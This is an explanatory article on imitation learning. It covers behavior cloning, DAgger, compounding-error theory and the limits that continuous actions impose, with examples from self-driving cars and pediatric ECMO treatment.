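# Imitation learning in driving and medicine: the limits of learning from recorded expert behavior

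## What is imitation learning, and why is it used in driving and medicine?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behavior. The *expert* is whoever produced the recordings, such as a driver for a self-driving car, an intensive-care clinician for a program that suggests treatment, or a surgeon for a surgical robot. The method suits tasks that require many decisions in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the aim as doing nearly as well as the expert on a measure of success that the learner never observes.

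### A car in its lane

The *state* is the description of the situation on which a decision is based. For a car keeping to its lane on a highway, it might include the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its direction, its speed and the bend of the road ahead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state more strictly, as the smallest set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines the system's future regardless of its past. The variables needed depend on the task. Position, orientation and speed may be enough for a car in city traffic, while the designers of a racing car also need to include the tires and suspension. Many learned driving systems receive a camera image and a few sensor readings, which their designers hope contain enough information.

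An *action* is what the driver does in a state, such as turning the wheel one degree to the right. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. A *demonstration* is an expert's trajectory that the learner trains on. The "expert" is whoever the learner imitates, and Foster and colleagues stress that they do not assume the expert is optimal.

A *policy* is a rule that maps each observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, a lane-keeping policy might steer a car slightly right when it is 20 centimeters left of center and pointing straight ahead. The *horizon*, written $H$, is the number of decisions in one task. Even a short task can have a large horizon. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small policy that makes 20 decisions a second in a driving simulator, so a one-minute drive has a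 horizon of 1,200.

### The behavior cloning objective

The simplest and most common form of imitation learning is *behavior cloning*. It treats the demonstrations as a pile of worked examples, with the state as the question and the expert's action as the answer, and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{nH} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_h^i \mid s_h^i\right)$$

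There are $n$ demonstrations of $H$ decisions each. At step $h$ of demonstration $i$, the expert was in state $s_h^i$ and took action $a_h^i$. The policy gives action $a$ in state $s$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The two sums and the fraction in front average over every recorded decision. "Arg max" means choosing the $\theta$ that makes this average as large as possible, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the result.

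The logarithm determines the penalty for each miss. Suppose the driver steered slightly right. A policy that gave this action a probability of 0.8 scores $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$, close to the best possible score of zero. A policy that gave it 0.01 scores about $-4.6$. The objective therefore heavily penalizes a policy that gives very low probability to what the expert did. Steering angle is continuous, so a probability density replaces the probability. If that density is a bell curve of fixed width, the objective is equivalent to minimizing the squared error between the predicted and recorded angles. Mean squared error is the usual choice for continuous driving actions, according to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

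The formula contains no term for a crash or a dead patient. It also contains no state that the expert did not visit.

### What the alternatives need

Three other families of methods attack the same problem with different ingredients.

| Method | Demonstrations | Expert on call during training | Environment to act in | Reward from the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Yes | No | No | No |
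| Interactive imitation | Usually, to start | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Usually | No, it infers one |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In *interactive imitation*, the learner drives, and the expert says what to do in the situations that result. The new answers go into the training set, and the cycle repeats. The data then includes recovery from the learner's own mistakes, but the expert has to label a great many situations.

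*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward, a numerical score for states and actions, that would explain the expert's behavior, and then trains a policy to maximize it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain intersection, while a policy trained on an inferred reward may learn the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which still helps at intersections the expert never saw. However, many rewards fit the same behavior, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior.

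In *reinforcement learning*, a policy learns from rewards rather than from an expert's example. It tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. An offline variant uses logged data instead of live trials, but someone still has to specify the reward.

### The appeal of copying

Writing that reward is harder than it sounds. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving company Waymo used a simple reward that penalized a car for getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. A policy trained on this reward alone swerved more than human drivers do and accelerated abruptly, because the reward did not penalize either behavior. When the researchers added a cloning term, the policy's actions came to resemble those in the logs.

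Good care is even harder to score. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) had to build a reward for treating children on ECMO, a machine that supports patients whose heart or lungs are failing. Physicians supplied target ranges and importance weights for eight measurements, and the reward subtracted five points for the first abnormal score for neurologic injury. The data can't show whether five points is the right penalty for an injury to a child's brain. Cloning doesn't require choosing a penalty because it copies clinicians' actions, which already reflect their trade-offs.

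Demonstrations accumulate as a by-product of ordinary work. Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and hospitals keep patient charts whether or not anyone plans to train a policy with them.

The remaining reason is that trial and error is too dangerous when errors hurt people. A beginner policy driving in traffic would have to learn from real collisions. Developers can move that practice into a simulator, but medicine mostly lacks this option. In an earlier study, *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, the same ECMO group (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) calls trial-and-error experimentation in a pediatric intensive care unit ethically and practically impossible.

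### ALVINN

Rahmani and colleagues begin the history of imitation learning for driving with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version did not imitate a human driver. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a small network on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the vehicle to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The network then steered a modified Chevrolet van along a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train on a human driver's steering instead, but he noted that accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake.

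Two years later, Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) that ALVINN could learn to control the van from a person's driving in under five minutes. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) described a problem with this method. A person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the camera never records the view from a car that has strayed. To simulate the missing views, Pomerleau used software that shifted each camera image left and right in quarter-meter steps, seven in each direction, and corrected the steering direction to match. Each real frame thus gave 15 training examples, the original and 14 simulated views.

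A second problem was that after a long straight stretch, the network would lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a stock of 200 road scenes. Each set of 15 new scenes replaced ten of the lowest-error scenes in the stock and five picked at random. With these fixes, the van drove at up to 20 miles per hour, its mechanical limit, on roads that included a dirt track, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway.

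The shifted images work because a programmer can use geometry to calculate roughly how the road would look from a quarter of a meter to the left, and how to steer back from there. Nobody can change a patient's chart in a similar way and calculate the right treatment for the changed chart.

### What the logs contain

Cloning needs pairs of states and actions, and raw logs often hold only the first half of each pair.

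Driving logs are at least dense, with 15 states per second in those of Lu and colleagues. Each state includes the car's own motion and what its perception system detected around it. The researchers reconstructed the actions by *inverse dynamics*, searching for the steering and acceleration that would have carried a simple model of the car from one logged position to the next. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise estimates acceleration and steering curvature from two consecutive states. For example, a car at 20 meters per second covers 1.33 meters in a fifteenth of a second. If its heading turns by 0.002 radians over that distance, it is on a curve with a radius of about 670 meters, and the steering can be calculated from that radius.

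Such reconstruction can be very accurate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), playing the inferred actions back through a simulator reproduced the logged paths with an average error of one millimeter. Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values made the reconstruction less accurate, so the researchers returned each vehicle to its logged position after every step to keep errors from building up.

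Some logs do record the action itself. For *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017), Volvo supplied recordings that gave about 2.5 million camera images, each paired with the driver's steering-wheel angle. The researchers still had to convert the angles to the curvature of the car's path, because the same angle turns different car models by different amounts.

Hospital records are sparser. Measurements come at irregular times, so the researchers in the first ECMO study averaged them into hourly windows. The data covered only 78 children, with a mean of 215 hours per child. The records did not mark when clinicians intervened, so the researchers had to infer it from the measurements. If the oxygen pressure in a child's arteries rose by more than 25 millimeters of mercury from one hour to the next, they assumed a clinician had acted to raise it.

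This resembles inverse dynamics but is a much weaker inference. Except in a skid or a gust, a car changes heading only when someone turns the wheel. A child's blood oxygen, however, can rise because a clinician changed a setting or because the lungs are recovering, and both cases get the same label. The group's later study switched to variables that clinicians control directly, such as blood flow through the ECMO circuit. That removes much of the ambiguity, though an hourly average can still hide a change that someone made and reversed within the hour.

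### What copying takes for granted

Cloning assumes that the expert is good. Its objective rewards only agreement with the expert, so a perfect copy of a tailgating driver gets a perfect score. Theory does not remove this assumption. Foster and colleagues measure the gap between the expert's performance and the learner's, and that gap is also zero when both drive equally badly.

Imitation learning also assumes that the record shows what the expert saw. A driver may slow down after making eye contact with a pedestrian, but the log will contain only the slowing. The first ECMO study described each hour by 23 measurements, their changes since the previous hour and two facts about the machine. It assumed that this summary contained everything in the patient's history that mattered for the next decision. The clinicians had more information than that, since they could at least look at the child.

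Finally, future states have to resemble past ones. The cloning objective averages over states the expert reached, but the policy will act in states it reaches itself. This difference is called *covariate shift*. It can come from a change in the environment, as when a policy trained on dry roads is used in snow or a treatment policy is used at another hospital. It can also come from the policy's own small errors, which compound as each one takes the car further from anything in the demonstrations.

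### Open loop and closed loop

Whether those errors show up depends on how one runs the policy. In an *open-loop* test, the policy predicts an action from a recorded state, and the tester compares it with what the expert did. The next state also comes from the recording, whatever the policy predicted. In *closed-loop* operation, the predicted action takes effect, and the next state results from it.

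Suppose a lane-keeping policy lets the car point half a degree to the left of the road. In the open-loop test this error stays tiny, because every new frame shows the human driver's car back in the middle of the lane. In the closed loop, at 20 meters per second, the car drifts left about 17 centimeters every second. Unless the policy has learned to correct the drift, a car with 85 centimeters to spare on each side crosses the line after about five seconds.

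Kieto's policy had a mean steering error of about 0.013, on a scale from −1 to 1, on held-out moments of the recorded drives. Kieto warns that this shows a close match to the expert in states the expert visited, but does not by itself show that the policy can drive. So Kieto let it drive in the simulator and observed it running for hours on empty roads without a collision, though this was not a scored benchmark. Testing a treatment policy this way would mean letting it treat patients. The ECMO researchers ruled that out for their policies and estimated the policies' value from the logged data instead.

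## How do small copying errors grow into large ones?

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a cloned policy's errors can compound until its performance gap with the expert grows with the square of the number of time steps, even if the policy seldom errs in the states the expert visits. For over a decade this was the standard theoretical case against behavior cloning. The result still holds, but newer work has changed the conclusions drawn from it.

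### Where each factor of H comes from

Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is outside its lane. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a task under policy $\pi$. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat{\pi}$ for the clone. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. An open-loop test estimates exactly this number. The theorem is

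$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon H^2$$

The proof is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state.

1. Until its first error, the clone has done just what the expert would have done, so it is in a state the expert would have reached. Its error rate there is still the one from the open-loop test.
2. The chance that the clone has erred at least once by a given step is at most the sum of the error rates at all steps so far. The rates at the $H$ steps average $\varepsilon$, so this sum cannot exceed $\varepsilon H$.
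3. After the first error, the open-loop test gives no information about the clone. The proof assumes the worst, which is that every later step costs the full 1.
4. Each step therefore has an expected extra cost of at most $\varepsilon H$. There are $H$ steps, which gives $\varepsilon H^2$.

One $H$ counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a single error can spoil.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, derive the same squared dependence on the horizon differently. They study tasks without a fixed end, in which each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The effective horizon is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to 100 steps. They first show that the clone's mix of states and actions can differ from the expert's by at most the effective horizon times the average difference per decision. They then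 bound how much this shift can change the total reward, which adds a second factor of the effective horizon. The second factor comes from adding up rewards over time, so only the first, which comes from the drift in states, is specific to copying and might be removed by a better method.

### One minute of driving

Take a car that makes 10 decisions a second, so that a one-minute drive has $H = 600$. Let the clone err on one decision in 10,000 ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$), and suppose it never recovers from a mistake. A step is then bad if the first error came at or before it, and the expected number of bad steps is

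$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^h\right]$$

| Length of drive | H | Chance of at least one error | Expected bad steps, no recovery | Expected bad steps if the expert corrects every error at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 5.8% | 18 | 0.06 |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 11% | 69 | 0.12 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 45% | 1,488 | 0.6 |

Doubling the drive from one minute to two roughly quadruples the number of bad steps the clone takes. The growth slows on longer drives because the number of bad steps cannot exceed the total number of steps.

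The average of 18 bad steps isn't typical of any drive. About 94% of one-minute drives contain no errors, and the rest contain about 300 bad steps each, which is about half a minute off course.

### The worst case

For this drive the theorem allows $\varepsilon H^2 = 36$ bad steps, twice the 18 in the table. The table assumes that errors are equally likely throughout, so the first one comes about halfway through on average. Ross and Bagnell constructed a small example that reaches the full amount. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the clone's cost in it as

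$$J(\hat{\pi}) = (1-\varepsilon H)\,J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon H^2$$

This is the loss of a policy that matches the expert with probability $1 - \varepsilon H$ and otherwise incurs the maximum loss at each of the $H$ steps.

A task with three states is enough to produce such behavior. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, use one with a start and two absorbing states, which no action can leave. The start is like a fork where one branch leads home and the other leads onto a road with no exit. The fork is one of the $H$ decisions in each demonstration, so a clone that errs only there, with probability $\varepsilon H$, has an average error rate of $\varepsilon$. With the numbers above, it takes the wrong branch 6% of the time and then spends all 600 steps on the wrong road, for an average of 36 bad steps per run.

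*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in Ross and Bagnell's example, which is that a clone that has seen a single demonstration of the task copies the right choices and performs as well as the expert. The example therefore shows how much a given error rate can hurt performance, but not how many demonstrations a learner needs to lower that rate.

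### DAgger

Ross and colleagues (2011) proposed an algorithm for interactive imitation called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in states the expert would not have entered:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states. The answers go into the training set but do not affect the drive.
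4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, old and new.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert may also take some of the actions, because a very poor first policy can otherwise fill the training set with states that later policies will never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The learner was a linear function from a 25-by-19-pixel image to a steering angle. A policy cloned from a human player did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger added one lap per round, about 1,000 labeled images. After five rounds its policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

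In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy trained to copy it often got stuck against one, because no demonstration began from that position. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same way, but the expert then labeled those moments with the correct action, and later policies learned to jump free.

### Recoverability

How much DAgger can promise depends on how bad a single mistake is. Let $\mu$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward and finishes the task. Ross and colleagues prove that

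$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu H \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in states that the learner itself reaches.

To see why, suppose the learner makes the first $t$ decisions of a drive and the expert makes the rest. The expert does all the driving at $t = 0$, and the learner does all of it at $t = H$. Raising $t$ by one transfers one decision from the expert to the learner. This changes the outcome only if the two disagree, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and a disagreement adds at most $\mu$. After $H$ such transfers, the total is at most $\mu H\varepsilon$.

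If an expert needs one second to bring the car back to the middle of the lane, $\mu$ is about 10 decisions, and the one-minute drive has at most about 0.6 expected bad steps instead of 18. At the fork, even the expert cannot get off the wrong road, so $\mu$ equals $H$ and the bound is again $\varepsilon H^2$. No training algorithm can change $\mu$, because it depends on the task and on the expert's skill. An expert can easily recover a car that is a little out of position, but not one that has pulled out in front of a truck. In medicine, a clinician can likewise turn down an oxygen setting that was too high for an hour but cannot undo a stroke.

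DAgger also needs a policy class (the set of policies from which training chooses) with at least one policy that copies the expert well in the states from all rounds. Its guarantee is relative to the lowest error that any single policy in the class achieves on those states. If every policy in the class copies the expert badly there, $\varepsilon$ stays high no matter how many labels the expert provides.

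### What asking costs

A half-trained policy has to drive the car to collect the states that its own steering leads to. One minute of driving produces 600 states, and for each one the person in the driver's seat must indicate how they would steer. They will struggle to do this in real time, because people steer by feeling how the car responds to them, and here it is responding to the policy.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, describes a common compromise called HG-DAgger. A person supervises the policy and takes control when it performs poorly, and the corrections become training data. This requires far fewer answers from the person, and the car responds when they steer. But if a cautious supervisor always steps in early, the data will contain many small corrections and no recoveries from serious trouble. According to the survey, adding such data helps only if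 the corrections are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

DAgger mostly can't be used on a hospital ward. Applied literally to ECMO, it would mean treating a child with the policy's settings while a clinician recorded the correct ones. Hospitals could instead run the policy alongside the clinicians without acting on its output, but then the clinicians' decisions produce every state, and nobody learns where the policy's decisions would have led. Clinicians could also answer questions about invented charts, but developers would need a trustworthy model of the patient to know which charts the policy's treatment would produce.

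### Asking does not always help

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any method can do when a task has a limited number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$, and the learner starts with no knowledge of them. With $N$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert, cloning falls short of the expert by at most about $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$. They proved that no method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor, even if it can question the expert throughout $N$ episodes of its own.

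This happens because some states remain unvisited after $N$ episodes. In those states, the learner has to guess, because it knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. The proof uses an environment in which a wrong guess hurts the learner's performance for the rest of the task. The result is consistent with DAgger's bound because $\mu$ is as large as $H$ in that environment. Asking the expert therefore helps when the learner can recover from its mistakes, but may not help otherwise.

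Knowing how the environment responds does help in general. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the expert in states the demonstrations contain. In other states, it uses the known dynamics to choose actions that lead it to visit each state about as often as the expert does. If the expert is deterministic, this improves the guarantee by a factor of at least $\sqrt{H}$, about 24 for the one-minute drive.

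Xu and colleagues analyze a related method, generative adversarial imitation learning. It trains a second network to tell the policy's behavior from the expert's, and it rewards the policy when that network classifies its behavior as the expert's. They show that the shortfall under this method grows linearly with the effective horizon, though they do not conclude that the method is better than cloning overall. Adversarial imitation needs no further answers from the expert, but it needs an environment to practice in, which hospitals mostly lack.

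### Counting errors by the drive

The classic argument assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as $H$ grows, but Foster and colleagues (2024) found that under certain conditions $\varepsilon$ falls as the demonstrations get longer.

Their analysis starts from the logarithm in the cloning objective. The probability of a whole recorded trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment's part is the same for every policy. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms therefore picks the policy under which the recorded trajectories, taken whole, are most likely. Standard statistics then limits how far the clone's trajectories can differ from the expert's, and that limit does not depend on their length. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall in reward is

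$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim R \cdot \frac{\log |\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $J$ stands for total reward instead of cost, $R$ is the most reward one trajectory can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". If each step can earn up to 1, $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If the whole task can earn at most 1, for example for arriving safely, the bound does not depend on the horizon.

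The earlier proof multiplied $\varepsilon$ by $H$ to get the chance of an error somewhere in the drive. Foster and colleagues bound this chance directly. A class of a million policies has $\log|\Pi| \approx 13.8$, so with 1,000 demonstrations the chance is on the order of 1.4%, whether the drives last a minute or an hour. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same driving rule, which lowers the error rate per decision enough to offset the larger number of decisions.

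This works only if the policy follows one rule throughout the drive. If it may follow a separate rule at each time step, a longer drive adds rules to learn as well as examples. The logarithm of the class size then grows in proportion to $H$, and the limit on error becomes quadratic in $H$ again. Rajaraman and colleagues allowed such policies, so their quadratic limit doesn't contradict the new linear one. A shared rule is a natural assumption for lane keeping, since the right way to steer doesn't depend on how long ago the drive began.

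Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning experts on tasks of different lengths in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and in an Atari video game. As the tasks got longer, the shortfall stayed the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in the Atari game.

The result is easy to overread because $n$ counts whole trajectories. A thousand one-hour drives give the same $n$ as a thousand one-minute drives, though they contain 60 times as much driving. Hospital data looks especially thin by this measure. The first ECMO study had more than 16,000 patient-hours but only 78 children, so with the same class of a million policies, $\log|\Pi|/n$ is about 0.18. Real experts may also act differently in the same state, and the guarantee for them contains the square root of $\log|\Pi|/n$. That raises the shortfall to about 12% of $R$ in the driving example and 42% in the ECMO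 one. Constant factors could change all these figures, but the gap between the two settings would remain.

### When the class does not contain the expert

The most demanding condition is *realizability*, meaning that some policy in the class acts exactly as the expert does. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that without it, part of the error remains even with more demonstrations and better optimization. In their driving example, someone directs traffic by hand at an intersection. A human driver understands the gestures, but a car whose perception system cannot read them has no policy available that matches the driver.

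Neither driving nor hospital care strictly meets the condition. Highway lane keeping probably comes close, since a camera shows most of what the driver steers by. City driving is further from meeting it, and hospital care is further still, because clinicians see and hear far more than the chart contains. Separately, a missing observation can mislead the learner about what an action does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for a broad group of methods, cloning errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous, even with full observation.

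Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that without realizability, when the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, cloning's error can again grow with the horizon $H$. In one of their constructions, the class contains a policy whose trajectories are very close to the expert's, but cloning selects another whose distance from the expert is larger by a factor on the order of $H$, up to the maximum possible distance. The logarithm in the training objective can make matters worse, because an otherwise excellent policy receives an infinitely bad score if it gives zero probability to one thing the expert did.

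Rohatgi and colleagues can avoid the infinite penalty if the learner has access to the expert's action probabilities, which logs of human drivers don't provide. The factor of $H$ is harder to remove. They show that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each time step can avoid it, including those used in interactive methods. A method that compares whole trajectories can in principle keep the factor constant, but it requires too much computation to be practical. For one simple family of models, they show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with $H$.

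Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that if a learner has to make some mistakes, it should make the less harmful ones. A car that cannot read gestures might wait too long at the intersection or go too early. An objective that only counts disagreements with the expert treats both as the same kind of error, and the learner has to interact with the environment to find out which one ends in a crash.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the learner practices from chosen starting states. States from the demonstrations can be useless to a learner that is less capable than the expert. For example, a humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never reach that point itself. They therefore also include states the learner can reach, taken from other data such as imperfect runs. This improved learning in simulated control and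 locomotion tasks.

### When the expert slips

Under the conditions of Foster and colleagues, no interactive method can beat cloning in the worst case, yet interactive methods often do better in practice. Misspecification is one explanation. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose another that holds even when the class contains the expert. In their model, the expert usually takes a good action but makes a random slip with probability $\eta$ at each step. The learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would without slips.

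Learning to do better than an error-prone expert from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with $H$. The formula contains $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, roughly one divided by the chance that a demonstration is free of slips. With a slip on 1% of decisions, only about one in 400 one-minute drives is clean, and a clean ten-minute drive practically never occurs. If the learner can instead ask the same expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the required number of rounds grows only with the square of $H$. Cloning can still match the expert, slips included, without the exponential growth. The paper's experiments used arithmetic and math problems, and it is unclear how well independent random slips describe a tired driver or a hurried clinician.

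### Learning when to stop

A policy can also limit the damage by stopping before it reaches situations it can't handle. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a method for this, with guarantees that weaken gradually when no available policy matches the expert. It measures the mismatch by the probability that a policy deviates from the expert at any time during the task. That probability grows with the length of the task. For a policy that errs on one decision in 10,000, it is 5.8% over a minute of driving and 97% over an hour. The method also requires a safe way to stop. A car can often pull over, but someone must still make the next decision for a child on ECMO, so a treatment policy that stops has to hand over to a clinician who is ready.

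## Why is copying harder when actions are continuous?

The guarantees described so far are based on how often the clone's action differs from the expert's. This works when there are only a few options, such as left and right at a fork, but not for a steering angle or the position of a surgical instrument, which the clone will almost never match exactly. If the expert turns the wheel by 2.000 degrees and the clone turns it by 2.001, that counts as a mistake, and the clone will make a similar one at almost every step.

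*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this with an easy learning problem. The expert's action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number does. From $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right action, so 1,000 examples bring the error down to about a thousandth. Yet its error rate $\varepsilon$ is still 1, because any action that doesn't exactly match the expert's counts as an error. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the quadratic bound on bad steps exceeds the number of steps in the task, so it guarantees nothing. The bound of Foster and colleagues also relies on exact matches and fails for the same reason. Rounding every angle to a tenth of a degree would make exact matches possible again, but rounding introduces small errors that can also grow.

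The useful questions are therefore how large an error is and whether it grows or shrinks afterward.

### Stability

A system is *stable* if the effects of a disturbance die out, as they do for a marble in a bowl but not for a pencil standing on its tip. To define this exactly, run the same system twice, once from state $x_1$ with actions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and once from $x'_1$ with actions $u'_1, u'_2, \dots$. The system is stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two such runs,

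$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

The double bars denote distance. The first term limits how much of the initial difference remains after $t$ steps. The sum limits the effect of each difference in the actions, with less weight on older differences. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a 1 mm difference shrinks to under 0.1 mm in 22 steps. A larger $C$ allows a difference to grow before it shrinks.

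A system is *open-loop stable* if this holds when the actions are fixed in advance. It is *closed-loop stable* under a given policy if this holds while the policy reacts to each new state. In the closed-loop case, the $u$'s are pushes added to the policy's own actions. An open-loop stable system can become unstable when a bad policy reacts to its state.

### A millimeter that grows

Suppose an instrument is $x_t$ millimeters off its intended path, and that this offset follows

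$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t$$

Without any action, the offset loses a tenth of its size at every step. The expert uses $u = -0.4x$, which halves it. The copy uses $u = +0.15x$, which multiplies it by 1.05. All three start at 1 mm:

| Step | Expert | No action | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 mm | 0.35 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.005 mm | 11 mm |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 13 cm |
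| 150 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.5 m |

Switching the copy off would have worked better than running it, but an open-loop test would not reveal this. The expert is never more than 1 mm off the path, and in those states the copy's action differs from the expert's by at most 0.55 mm. Averaged over a demonstration of 100 steps, the difference is about 0.011 mm, because the expert's offset disappears almost immediately.

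This example illustrates the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues but does not prove it. A competent learner would not make this mistake, because it could work out the expert's factor of −0.4 from a single noiseless pair of offset and action. Proving the theorem requires a problem in which the demonstrations do not determine the right correction.

### Two systems that look the same

Simchowitz and colleagues build such a problem from two candidate systems, each with its own expert. Both systems are stable, whether left alone or controlled by their own expert. The state can be off in two directions, but in the demonstrations it moves in only one. Although the systems differ in the other direction, they and their experts behave identically in the demonstrated one, so the learner cannot tell which system it is in.

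Suppose the learner copies what it sees and responds to a hidden offset $x$ with the action $ax$. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies the offset by $1.2 + a$ in the first system and by $-0.95 + a$ in the second. The offset shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. The two multipliers are always 2.15 apart, so at least one falls outside that range. Even the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, gives multipliers of 1.075 and −1.075, so the size of the offset grows by 7.5% per step in either system.

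A learner that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not be imitating the expert. In the first system, a hidden offset dies out only because the two directions influence each other. The expert's visible actions cancel part of that influence, so a learner that copies them removes what kept the system stable.

Hidden offsets arise in runs that start where the expert's action follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate. The expert's first action brings the offset to exactly zero, but the learner's approximation leaves a small one, and no demonstration shows how to correct it.

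Let $\varepsilon_n$ now stand for the size of the action error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations. The theorem is that for any learner restricted to simple policies, some problem in the family makes the extra cost at least

$$c \cdot \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \text{a cap}\right\}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the cap depends on how smooth the learner's policies are. For 100 steps the factor $1.05^H$ is about 130. For the one-minute drive with 600 steps it is about five trillion, so any realistic error would reach the cap.

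A policy is *simple* here if it uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. A smooth network trained on squared error, the usual choice for driving, meets this definition. Changing the training method does not help as long as the learner has only the demonstrations and returns a simple policy. The result covers inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment, and offline reinforcement learning even when the learner knows the reward. But it is a worst-case result and does not show that the problem arises in lane keeping or drug dosing.

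The situation is worse if the system is stable only while the expert controls it. The factor is then $2^H$, and it applies to every policy, including those with memory or elaborate randomness. The proof works only if the state has enough variables, at least 57 for a horizon of 600.

### Ways around the bound

For stable systems, a more complex policy can avoid the problem in this construction. Simchowitz and colleagues explain this with a one-dimensional system in which each step multiplies an offset by either $+\rho$ or $-\rho$, with $\rho$ now greater than 1. The learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between the two possible corrections soon applies the right one, which brings the offset to exactly zero. A policy with memory can work out the sign by comparing successive states.

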